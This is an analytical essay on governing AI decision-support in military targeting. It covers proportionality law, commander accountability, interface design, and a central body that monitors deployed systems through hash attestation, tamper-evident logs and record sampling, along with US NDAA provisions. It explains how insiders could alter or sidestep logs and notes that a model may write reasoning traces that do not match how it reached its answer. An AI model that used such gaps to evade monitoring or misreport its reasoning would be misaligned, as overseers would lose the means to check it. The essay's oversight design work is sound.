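The legal test for a commander's decision is what a competent commander could reasonably have concluded at the time. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, an ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) report on an expert meeting, traces the phrase "reasonable military commander" to a review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, written for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The reviewers accepted that commanders with different training and combat experience might disagree in close cases, but expected many to agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate.

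The tribunal gave a fuller test in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a commander is not guilty merely because civilians died, but must use the available information reasonably. Nobody at the ICRC's meeting disputed that commanders must also look for information. Suppose a liaison officer in the fictional brigade has heard that a clinic moved into the farm. A commander who approved the strike without asking around could not easily defend the decision by saying that the screen showed no clinic.

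The experts disagreed about how objective the standard is. One thought it inherently subjective, even though commanders must act honestly and rationally, while another insisted that the law must aim for decisions based on objective criteria. The report also mentions research in which people with military expertise reacted very differently to similar scenarios. This is a difficulty for this view, because the same strike might go ahead or not depending on who was on duty. Santoro could cite the same research to support setting thresholds in doctrine. The experts' remedies included legal education, exercises, military lawyers, technical help with estimating harm and referral to a higher commander, all of which leave the decision with a person.

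Good software may also raise the standard commanders must meet. The US Law of War Manual requires decision-makers to assess the information available to them in good faith. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) that commanders who have AI decision support must therefore understand how it works. She also asks, but does not settle, whether a commander who failed to use such a system could fall short of good faith.

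### Why supporters say proportionality needs a person

Software can help estimate how many civilians a strike would harm, but the estimate does not settle whether that harm is excessive. Suppose one strike on the farm has a 10 per cent chance of killing 20 civilians and another is certain to kill 2. The expected number of deaths is 2 in both cases, but the law does not specify whether a commander should treat the strikes alike. It also does not specify how many deaths destroying one rocket launcher could justify. The answer depends on such things as what the launcher threatens and whether the brigade could hit it later on open ground.

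Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that decision-support software encourages commanders to treat this judgement as arithmetic. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may not need higher approval. Dorsey fears that people come to read this number as the amount of harm the law allows. A machine's estimate could have a similar effect through anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls later judgements towards it. If the software predicts 2 deaths and the liaison officer then mentions the clinic, the commander may raise the estimate only to 4 when the right figure is 30. In a later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey warns that over-reliance on such software could make civilian harm seem normal.

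Some harm is also hard to count. The ICRC's experts discussed an attack on a power station that supplies both an enemy command post and a hospital. The commander knows that the hospital has a week of fuel for its generators, but not whether more will arrive. An estimate built around blast damage could miss the harm to patients. The expert who raised the example had no ready way to measure that harm but thought the commander still had to consider it.

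Dorsey makes a weaker argument when she says that AI cannot handle ambiguity, deception or incomplete intelligence because it processes data deterministically. That description fits older rule-based software better than today's language models, which *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes as "inherently probabilistic". If the case for human judgement depended on machines having poor judgement, it would weaken as models improved. The argument from responsibility would still hold even if a model's estimates were more accurate than a lawyer's.

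### One accountable person for each engagement

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that states and commanders cannot outsource their legal duties to technology, and that command responsibility persists however autonomous a system becomes. Commanders who know that an investigator can question them and a court can punish them have a reason to examine a strike more carefully before approving it.

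Rosen and Anderson-Samways turn this principle into a rule. They want the Pentagon to designate one individual in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle.

In the brigade, the targeting officer would check the identification before accepting the two vehicles as a target. The planner and the legal adviser would check it again when they chose a weapon, as would the commander before approving the strike. Somebody would also look at the farm just before the guns fired, because the law requires an attacker to reassess if more civilians are present than expected. The commander would be accountable, but could not make the decision well if the earlier checks were careless.

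Naming one person as responsible could also misplace the blame. If the brigade's map was wrong because an intelligence agency had neglected it for years, the commander might have acted reasonably. The ICRC's experts noted that a state can break the law even when no individual is criminally responsible, and thought that a state might remain responsible after giving a decision to someone too inexperienced to make it. Holding the commander accountable is therefore compatible with Santoro's proposal to extend responsibility to designers and testers. Ezekannagha would also appoint people at each level of command to manage the system and monitor its updates.

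Responsibility often depends on what a commander knew or should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that this is harder to trace when software filters and combines information before it reaches the commander. It would also be unfair to hold a commander accountable for facts that the software had hidden. Most of the design requirements below are meant to prevent that.

### What the screen must show

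Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes users who apply the law to a picture of the situation that they cannot test. The picture may be wrong in ways the interface does not reveal. A screen that showed only "rocket launcher, 0.8" would have this fault. The table uses invented details to show what the brigade's targeting officer could see instead.

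| Item | What the screen shows for the farm | What the targeting officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Drone video and a radio bearing, with links to both | Watch the video and question the drone operator |
| Age of the data | Video: 6 minutes; radio bearing: 22 minutes; map entry listing the farm as empty: 14 months | Disregard the map entry and ask who is there now |
| Uncertainty | Launcher: 0.8; in tests, nominations with this score were right 7 times in 10 | Ask for another sensor |
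| Rejected alternatives | Farm machinery under a cover; a decoy | Look for details that would tell them apart |
| Gaps | Nobody has seen inside the farmhouse; no sensor has covered the road for 18 minutes | Send the drone back to the road |

This nomination would satisfy the pattern from the previous section because two sources identified the target within 30 minutes. But the screen also shows the officer reasons to wait. The column of refugees could be in the gap on the road, and a low civilian-harm estimate would mean little until the drone had surveyed the area again.

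The age of each item matters because software can use an old record as readily as a new one. Woodcock and Dorsey think outdated records contributed to the US strike that hit a school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The uncertainty figure needs a test result beside it, since a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean the system is right 80 per cent of the time. Even if the score for the launcher is accurate, the commander cannot use it to determine who is in the farmhouse.

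A targeting officer can watch the video and recognise a launcher without knowing how the model detected it. An article in Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, therefore goes too far when it argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target is "not verifying anything" because nobody can trace how the model reached its output. The objection is much stronger when the officer has nothing to look at, for instance when software infers from phone records that a man is a fighter.

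Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to produce reasoning traces (written accounts of the steps a model took) that are faithful as well as readable. A model can write a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, so a trace should supplement the original sources and never replace them.

### Time, refusal, training and reasons

Woodcock and Dorsey defend some of the delay that designers often treat as waste, because people use that time to verify information, have doubts and consider the law. A minimum review time would protect it. For example, the brigade's system could reject an approval until the officer had opened both sources and five minutes had passed, but accept a refusal at once.

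A timer cannot make anyone read, and a fixed minimum review time would endanger troops under fire. The ICRC's experts accepted that soldiers in an ambush typically cannot carry out a full proportionality assessment. But Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot choose a method that shortens the time for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse. When the launcher is about to fire, the enemy has set the deadline, but if the brigade wants to clear 40 nominations before dawn, it has set its own deadline and should allow the full five minutes.

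Assaad and Dorsey want people to keep the authority to question or override a recommendation, particularly when time is short. Ezekannagha would require that operators be able to edit fire commands. If they can neither change nor override a command, she argues, the system in effect makes the legal determination, even if a person formally authorises the strike.

That authority means little if using it damages an officer's career. The brigade could record refusals without counting them in performance reports, and a superior who reversed one could accept accountability for the decision in writing. If the commander refused to strike and the launcher then killed soldiers, investigators should judge the refusal as they would an approval, by what the commander reasonably knew at the time.

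Dorsey warns that commanders who repeatedly accept recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves, so training has to preserve that skill. Ezekannagha proposes regular exercises, some as often as weekly, and training in recognising flawed or incomplete inputs. For the brigade, instructors could plant an old map entry in an exercise and see whether anyone challenges it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that a force should test the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and working pace. A model that performs acceptably on a benchmark may behave very differently when staff have only seconds to judge each output.

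The last requirement is a record of the commander's reasons. The ICRC's report mentions a suggestion that warring parties keep records of their proportionality decisions and release them later, which would help outsiders review them. The brigade commander might write: "Refused. Clinic reported at the farm last night. Need a new look at the buildings and the road." The commander should write this personally, because a justification the system drafted would reveal little about what the commander had considered. Even a short note takes time, though, and in an emergency the commander might have to dictate it afterwards.

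### Whether some judgements should exclude AI

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and could exclude people from legally significant decisions. They draw on reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023. If they are right, a better approval screen would not resolve Annett and Giordano's objection that final approval comes too late.

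Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign go further and call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until several conditions are met. Systems could not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights. They would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and they would have to work at a speed and scale that their users could mentally handle. States would also have to ensure that life-and-death decisions were deliberate and informed, and not automated in practice.

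The argument is that a better screen cannot make up for system errors that nobody understands. Human Rights Watch points out that tests and simulations show only some of the ways AI systems fail, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. The brigade could not fix this by adding a five-minute timer, because the officer might spend all five minutes studying evidence that the system had selected badly.

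The drawbacks of a moratorium depend heavily on what counts as the "basis" for a decision. The farm nomination would presumably count, because the software found the vehicles and proposed them as a target. It is less clear whether the moratorium would cover software that spotted refugees on the road and warned against firing. Dorsey herself accepts that decision support can sometimes help protect civilians, and Ezekannagha argues that using AI can itself be a precaution. A rule that allowed warnings but prohibited nominations would keep some of that benefit, although an enemy could exploit it by faking signs of civilians.

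A narrower exclusion would cover only the judgement of whether the expected harm is excessive. The software could estimate the blast area and count the people visible in the video, but it could not label the strike proportionate or recommend approval on that ground. This fits the position of the ICRC experts, who included technical help with estimating harm among the ways to make assessments more objective. The exclusion would not remove anchoring, because the commander would still see a number. The commander could reduce it by writing down an expected level of harm before looking at the system's estimate.

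### What this view accepts in advance approval

Supporters of this view can accept action patterns as limits on the machine. The strike pattern already requires the commander's approval, so it does not conflict with judging each case. But they reject treating a passed check as a reason to fire. The check would establish only that the system was allowed to show the commander the draft. The commander would then have to decide whether to attack this farm tonight. Ezekannagha sees the greatest legal risk when a commander accepts a recommendation as though someone had already completed the proportionality assessment.

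A pattern could therefore send any draft with an estimate above 5 civilian deaths to a higher commander, but it could not declare drafts with estimates below 5 lawful. The rule for sending drafts to a higher commander still carries the risk that Dorsey sees in casualty cut-offs, because staff may come to treat an estimate of 4 deaths as acceptable. Devitt's advance control directive is harder to reconcile with this view because it lets a machine act when no person could follow events.

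Supporters differ on how much a commander can settle in advance. Ezekannagha says units can apply proportionality partly through a commander's existing attack guidance, which sets the response to each type of target. She writes about counterfire, in which artillery fires back at enemy artillery. Enemy guns are always lawful targets, so the main uncertainties are whether they have moved and which civilians are nearby. Commanders can therefore settle more in advance than they could for, say, a man whom software had identified as a fighter. She would still require approval at a defined level before anyone changed the harm-estimation settings, the no-strike lists or the limits taken from the rules of engagement.

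Both views also support a new review when a system's use changes. Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven, a US military system that began by analysing video and was later adapted by operators for targeting. They call this "intention creep". Approval to sort footage is little evidence that the same software should nominate targets, even if its code has barely changed.

### Ninety seconds to decide

An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, shows how hard this view is to apply. At 2:47 am, a commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied intelligence staff whom the commander has never met have spent 16 hours studying the target's pattern of life. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

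The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", then improvises a question for the allied intelligence staff. The commander authorises the strike, which goes as planned, but thinks about it for six months. According to the essay, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify which standard applies here, and the commander was lucky that the improvised process turned out to be the right one. Even if the score of 0.94 means that 94 in 100 such recommendations are correct, the commander cannot tell from it whether this is one of the 6 that are wrong.

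The essay proposes five procedures that units could try before official doctrine arrives:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each.
- Staff flag recommendations that rest on doubtful training data, which leads to closer documentation and review but does not stop the strike.
- A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
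- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- The unit keeps a record of each strike and reviews it afterwards.

With 30 seconds for five questions, the legal officer would have six seconds for each, including the answer. That may be enough to confirm that evidence independent of the AI exists, but not to find it. Staff would have to gather the evidence and decide how much is enough before the 90 seconds began, which brings this view closer to advance approval than its supporters may intend. The essay ends by reminding commanders, "You can say no." Refusing is quick, but a commander who refused whenever 90 seconds was too short might refuse most of the system's proposals.

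## Third view: have a central body monitor every deployed system

A commander who refuses a bad recommendation protects the people at one farm. If 50 headquarters use the same software, another may accept a similar recommendation the next night. Supporters of central monitoring therefore want an organisation outside the units to watch how the software behaves at all of them.

### What one headquarters cannot see

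Suppose the software occasionally counts one drone video as two independent sources. For illustration, assume this happens in 1 of every 1,000 nominations and each headquarters receives 100 nominations a month. A single headquarters would see the fault about once every ten months, perhaps after half its staff had moved on, and would probably dismiss it as an isolated error. Across all 50 headquarters, the fault would occur about five times a month. Someone who received all their records could notice fairly soon that the cases had the same cause.

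During the Iraq War in 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Ten days later, a different battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the system's performance as a whole. It found weaknesses that crews shared, including unreliable identification of friendly aircraft and a way of operating that relied too much on automation. No crew could have established from its own engagement that others shared these weaknesses. But the task force reported nearly two years after the war began, so a central body would have to work much faster to protect the next aircraft.

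Supporters also argue that commanders should not be the only judges of their own compliance. If a brigade's staff habitually skipped a precondition, the brigade commander would decide whether that mattered, and the decision could affect the commander's own career. In 2020, the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, who works outside the chain of command, found credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The inquiry also found that units had reported engagements in stock phrases that made them appear to comply with the rules of engagement. Although the case did not involve AI, it suggests that an overseer who relies on units' own accounts may learn very little.

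### Registering systems and checking versions

The central body would first need a register of what is in use. It would list each system, the headquarters using it, the responsible commander, the active patterns and the exact version of the model and the software around it. This detail matters because three versions of a model, two sets of confidence thresholds and four pattern libraries make 24 possible combinations, and the specialists may have tested only a few of them. The body would also use the register to work out whom to warn when it finds a fault.

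The next step is to prove that the version on the brigade's server is the one the specialists audited. Engineers can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file, even to one confidence threshold, produces a different hash, and making a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The specialists record the hashes of everything they audit. When the brigade's server starts, a security chip calculates the hashes again, signs the result and sends it to the central body. The body supplies a new random number each time, which the chip must include in its reply, so nobody can resend an old reply.

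Matching hashes show that the software is the software that was audited, but not that the audit was any good. The method also works only if the force holds the files. If the brigade uses a commercial model over a network, the supplier could change the model on its own servers, and the brigade could check only its own end of the connection. The contract would then have to fix the version, and the central body could repeat a set of test questions to look for changes in behaviour. Maps and intelligence databases change too often for a fixed hash to be much use, so the system's records must show which data it used each time.

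### Keeping tamper-evident records

For each action, the log should contain the proposal, the pattern that covered it, the data behind it, the result of the authorization check and the name of anyone who approved or refused. It should also keep the candidates the software discarded.

A log is tamper-evident if people can detect changes to it afterwards. Usually, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Suppose the drone was away from its road for 27 minutes when the pattern allowed 20, and somebody edits entry 500 to hide this. The hash of entry 500 no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so the person must also change entry 501, then entry 502, and so on to the end.

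An insider who controlled the server could do all of that in seconds. The brigade would therefore send its newest hash to the central body at regular intervals, such as every hour. Once the body has that hash, nobody at the brigade can rewrite the earlier entries without causing a mismatch. An insider could still alter entries made since the last hash was sent, and that period would be longer if the headquarters lost its communications.

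The technique protects only what the software recorded. If a staff officer copies a suggestion into an ordinary email, the log won't show it. To find such cases, the body would compare the brigade's log with records from other equipment, such as the drone's flight recorder and the artillery's list of rounds fired. A fire mission with no matching draft might be normal, since artillery often fires without help from AI, but ten missions against targets the software had nominated, with no recorded approvals, would need an explanation.

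### Comparing every action and sampling a few

Software at the central body could compare every recorded action with the approved patterns a second time. The authorization check has already done this once, but the second comparison happens later and can draw on more information. It could reveal that a headquarters was still using an expired pattern, or that the authorization check had a fault. The software could also examine the combined effect of actions over time and reveal, for example, that several permitted drone flights had together left a road unwatched. An analyst who found this problem at one headquarters could search for it at the other 49 that afternoon.

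Automatic comparison fails when the record is misleading, for instance when it lists one video as two sources. Specialists therefore need to read some records in full and trace the evidence to its origin. They cannot read every record, so they take a random sample.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 breaks a pattern in a way that only a specialist would notice. The probability that a randomly chosen record is clean is 0.999, and the probability that *n* such records are all clean is 0.999ⁿ. The table gives this probability and the time needed to check the records at 10 minutes each.

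| Records checked | Chance of missing every breach | Specialist time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 37% | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 5% | 500 hours |
| 4,600 | 1% | 767 hours |

Checking 3,000 records would take three specialists about a month. If they found no breaches, they could be fairly confident that the breach rate was below 1 in 1,000. But if the 50 headquarters together recorded 100,000 actions a month, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly 100 breaches a month.

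These figures also assume that specialists recognise every breach they read. If they recognised only half, a review of 3,000 records would find no breaches about 22 per cent of the time. If breaches occurred in only 1 in 10,000 records, a sample of that size would contain none about 74 per cent of the time, even before allowing for breaches that specialists fail to recognise. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for a very rare error that could kill many people, and the body would do better to review every strike draft above a certain estimate of civilian harm.

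Specialists can find breaches by reading far fewer records when they know where to look. Suppose all 100 of a month's breaches came from one headquarters that had just installed an update and recorded 2,000 actions that month. Its breach rate would be 5 per cent, and a sample of 60 of its records would miss every breach about 5 per cent of the time, the same as a sample of 3,000 records from the whole force. Specialists could use the register to see which headquarters had changed versions. The body should still sample some records at random from across the force, because it will not always know where the trouble is. No headquarters should be able to choose or predict which of its records the specialists will read.

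### Grading incidents and withdrawing permissions

Units would soon ignore a central body that treated every breach as an emergency. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have an official sort incidents by whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response, but it gives no criteria for choosing between them. The table shows how the levels might apply to the fictional brigade's software.

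| Level | Invented incident | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Local | An operator ignored an alert, and the drone stayed away from its road for 27 minutes | The brigade retrains the operator |
| Programme | A new version of the software counts one video as two sources | Every headquarters with that version goes back to the previous one |
| Department-wide | A map database that several different systems use lists occupied buildings as empty | The department stops all of those systems drafting strikes until somebody has corrected the map and tested the correction |

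The body would also need powers that match these levels. It might suspend one pattern, require an earlier version or recall a system. The House draft would require a written corrective action plan for an incident that needed a department-wide response. Someone would also have to confirm that any measures in the plan were in place before operational use of the system continued.

A recall can also cause harm. After six months of using software to watch for refugees, a headquarters may no longer have enough people to do the job by hand. Suspending single patterns would reduce this risk, since the body could stop strike drafts and leave the refugee warnings running. Regular practice without the software would also help.

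### What section 1533 requires

US law requires a small part of this design. Section 1533 of the 2026 fiscal year National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, took effect in December 2025. Its text appears in the AI legislation database AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The section orders the Pentagon to create a cross-functional team, drawn from several parts of the department, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

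| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in particular areas of work |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete a standard framework for assessing AI models, and a governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Complete assessments of all major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | Choose a successor to the team |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team |

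The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also develop a process for reviewing and approving the department's uses of AI, including military ones. This process comes closest to auditing action patterns, but a "use case", such as finding artillery targets, could be much broader than a pattern.

There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon established the team by 1 June. The act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but it does not require a public announcement. Since the duty to brief begins only when the Pentagon completes a step, missing a deadline does not by itself trigger a briefing.

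Congress defined a major AI system narrowly, as one that has at least 500 users in the department each year and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A strike-planning tool with 40 users at each of 12 headquarters would have only 480 users, so it would be exempt from the required assessment. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. They also think the timetable is slow, because developers release new frontier models many times a year, and they object that the act does not define terms such as "governance structures".

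The section provides more for assessment than for monitoring. It directs the team to set periods for validating models, so repeated assessments are possible. It does not require systems to keep logs or units to report incidents, and it gives the team no power of its own to halt anything.

### What Congress may add

The House draft would fill several of these gaps, although its wording may have changed when members amended the bill before the House passed it. Section 1501 would create a central programme for AI incidents across the department, under an official the secretary chooses. Units would have to report incidents "promptly", but the draft sets no deadline in hours. The programme would include a way to obtain the relevant logs and model information, and the official would look for recurring faults and issue alerts.

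The definition of an incident fits the four-part design well. It covers unintended harm, serious loss of performance, and any case in which a system "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". If a system moved a drone without a valid pattern, that would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. Near misses also count if they could have caused significant harm in reasonably foreseeable circumstances.

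Section 1513 would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and its related policies so that they extend beyond weapons to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft expressly includes target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. The new policies would need rules on approval, testing, human intervention, traceability and periodic review. Until the end of 2032, Congress would receive a report at least twice a year on which systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended.

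Those reports could be the start of a register. Another House section, on deploying commercial models quickly, would create a registry of version histories and compliance, but only for AI on platforms that several parts of the department use, so it could leave out a targeting tool built for a single mission. Neither section 1533 nor these House provisions would require anyone to compare a system's actions with approved patterns or to sample its records.

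The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own text in June 2026. As the Arms Control Association describes it, covered systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and give the people controlling them enough information to monitor the systems. The text would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks how equipment performs in realistic conditions, would have to ensure that the systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could reject the cut. If it doesn't, the office could hardly test many more systems, particularly if each major update needed a new test.

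None of these proposals was law by mid-November. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked a motion to take up the Senate version. The motion won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, according to Zengerle's *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The dispute was mainly about the Iran war, but Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reports that Democrats also objected to the growth in defence spending.

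In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong rules on military AI. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that members were still arguing over an unrelated section on 12 November. The delay is not unusual. Since the 1977 fiscal year, these acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, and the 2026 act took 78 days. Both chambers would normally have to agree on one text and vote on it again, so the AI provisions could still change or be dropped.

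### Arrangements in Britain and Australia

Britain has an independent regulator for military safety, though it was not designed for decision-support AI. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave severely criticised how the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had managed the aircraft's safety. The ministry created a separate military aviation regulator the following year, and in 2015 combined it with other safety regulators and accident investigators to form the Defence Safety Authority. The authority is part of the ministry but is independent of the commands that operate the equipment.

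It deals with accidents, however, and a strike that hits the wrong building because of a bad recommendation also raises questions of targeting law. Britain's main directive on military AI, JSP 936 of 2024, relies largely on senior officers whom each defence organisation makes responsible for its AI. These officers know their systems well, but they belong to the organisations whose work they check.

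Australia's Inspector-General is more independent of the units and can investigate them without a commander's permission. But the office mostly investigates after something has gone wrong, and much of the conduct its Afghanistan inquiry examined was years old when the inquiry reported. Neither country has publicly described a body that collects records from every deployed decision-support system. A body with the Defence Safety Authority's technical staff and the Inspector-General's independence from command would be closer to the proposed design than either institution is now.

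### Secrecy

A central archive of every target nomination would be extremely useful to an enemy. It would show what a force's sensors can detect, which sources it trusts and how long its staff take to decide. An ally that supplied intelligence might also forbid the brigade to pass it on.

The body could avoid holding most of this material. A hash reveals almost nothing about the record behind it, so each headquarters could keep its full records and send only hashes and a few basic details, such as the pattern and the time. Cleared specialists would request the sampled records or read them on site. The automatic comparison would have to run at each headquarters, on software that the body could verify in the same way as the model. This is more work than running one large database, and if a headquarters were destroyed in the fighting, its records would be lost unless it had kept a copy elsewhere.

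Secrecy also limits what the public can learn. Under section 1501, the Pentagon would send Congress an unclassified report each year with the number of incidents at each level, and could put details in a classified annex. The totals would be hard to interpret, because a rise from 200 reported incidents to 400 might mean that the software had become worse, that more units were using it, or that staff had become more willing to report.

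### Overseers who also promote AI

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who heads the section 1533 team, is also responsible for spreading AI through the department. The section itself combines the two jobs in one sentence, which requires the team to develop a framework for evaluating models and for the "enablement of the rapid development or procurement" of them. The House bill would require the same officer to measure how quickly the department deploys new models and report on progress each year. An office that had promised Congress faster deployment would find it awkward to announce that a widely used model had to be withdrawn.

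The organisations that lead in particular areas might have a similar conflict, because they are chosen partly for having "equities", or interests, in the area. For targeting software, the lead organisation could be a command that already depends on it.

The case for this arrangement is reasonable, but it supports sharing engineers rather than giving one person both jobs. The people who deploy AI have the engineers, the access and the contracts, and a separate office without them would have to take much on trust. Wholly independent inspectors might also reject useful systems because nobody would blame them for the delay. The official who grades incidents could work with the same engineers but have a separate budget, report directly to the secretary and to Congress, and play no part in meeting deployment targets. The operational test office already has much of this independence, which makes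 the proposed cut more worrying. Section 1501 leaves the choice open because it specifies only "an appropriate official".

### Commanders who avoid reporting

A commander who reports an incident can lose the system in the middle of an operation while somebody fixes the fault. Section 1501 would protect people who report in good faith, including contractors and their subcontractors, from retaliation, but it would not prevent that loss. A commander who needed the software that week might call the problem operator error and keep using it.

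Civil aviation has reduced a similar reluctance by separating reports from punishment. In the United States, pilots report confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Section 1501 requires the Pentagon to draw on established safety reporting programmes, and a military version could send reports to someone outside the chain of command. The protection should have limits, and a soldier who deliberately approved an unlawful strike should still face prosecution after reporting it.

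The body can use sampling to test whether units are reporting honestly. Suppose specialists check 3,000 of the month's 100,000 records and find 3 breaches, while the headquarters have reported only 12. The sample suggests about 100 breaches in total, although with so few found, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290. Even 20 is well above 12, so the body would have good reason to look for the missing reports.

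### Misuse of central power

A central pattern library lets a few people change in one afternoon what 50 headquarters are allowed to do. If an official removed the requirement for legal advice from the strike pattern, the change could reach every headquarters as an ordinary update. Without the library, the official would have to persuade 50 commanders or give them an order that some might question. Central monitoring was meant to stop commanders from judging themselves, but it could also remove the protection that comes from needing many people to cooperate.

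The simplest safeguard is to hold the central body to the same rule as commanders, so that it can narrow permissions but needs a new audit to widen them. A commander's own tighter limits would stay in force whatever the library allowed. This would not stop a defence minister who controlled both the body and the specialists from widening permissions, but notifying the legislature would make the change harder to hide. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must already tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the requirements of Directive 3000.09 for a weapon. A similar rule could apply when the Pentagon loosened a pattern for headquarters software.

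Even if the body can only narrow permissions, an enemy who stole the keys for sending recall orders could shut down every headquarters' software an hour before an attack. To guard against this, the body could require two officials in different places to sign each order, and headquarters could confirm it over a separate channel. Commanders in contact with the enemy might also be allowed to delay a recall for a few hours if they recorded their reasons, unless the fault that prompted it was likely to cause unlawful strikes. That exception would be hard to apply under pressure, because at first nobody may know what the fault is likely to cause.

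A complete history of refusals would also let a superior identify the commanders who most often turned down strikes and replace them with more compliant officers. The body could withhold names from routine reports and release them only for a formal investigation. It should also record its own searches and recall orders in a tamper-evident log, and an inspector general or a legislative committee should hold the hashes. Anyone who then looked up every refusal by one brigade commander would leave a record that they could not erase alone.

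## Fourth view: keep oversight light so that forces can act fast

Audits, minimum review times and central recalls all take time, which supporters of light oversight consider a military disadvantage. They think the laws of war, rules of engagement and the commander's own responsibility already limit how commanders use AI, and that another layer of approval would mostly delay software that could save soldiers' lives. Official US policy has been close to this view since January 2026.

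### How slow approval can lose a battle

Suppose the rocket launcher at the farm fires and leaves within 10 minutes. If the brigade needs 12 minutes to nominate it as a target, take legal advice and approve a strike, the shells will land on an empty farmyard and the launcher will fire again from somewhere else. A review that prevents one wrongful strike may also give the launcher's crew time to kill people.

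The argument also applies to the months before a battle. If specialists need 90 days to audit a new model, the brigade will always use one that is at least 90 days old, while an enemy who skips the audit uses something newer. The old model may also be more dangerous. Suppose 3 in every 100 of its nominations are lorries nominated by mistake, compared with 1 in 100 for its replacement. At 1,000 nominations a month, a 90-day wait produces about 60 extra false nominations. This is probably the best argument for speed, because it is based on the same harm that worries the critics. But someone has to test the new model to know that it is better in the brigade's conditions.

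Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, makes the military case for speed in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, he also thinks the Pentagon has historically deployed too little AI.

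This view has some support outside the Pentagon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the slow purchase of innovative technology among the weaknesses that US operations in 2026 exposed. But the committee was discussing procurement in general, along with munitions stocks and industrial capacity, so its finding supports faster buying more directly than it supports lighter review of targeting software.

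### The limits that already apply

A US commander who uses decision-support software must still obey the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and can face a court-martial for breaking them. Supporters see no reason for a software recommendation to change this. If the brigade commander ignores the report of a clinic at the farm, he or she is as answerable as if a staff officer had proposed the target. They argue that a library of action patterns repeats rules that already bind everyone and adds another source of delay.

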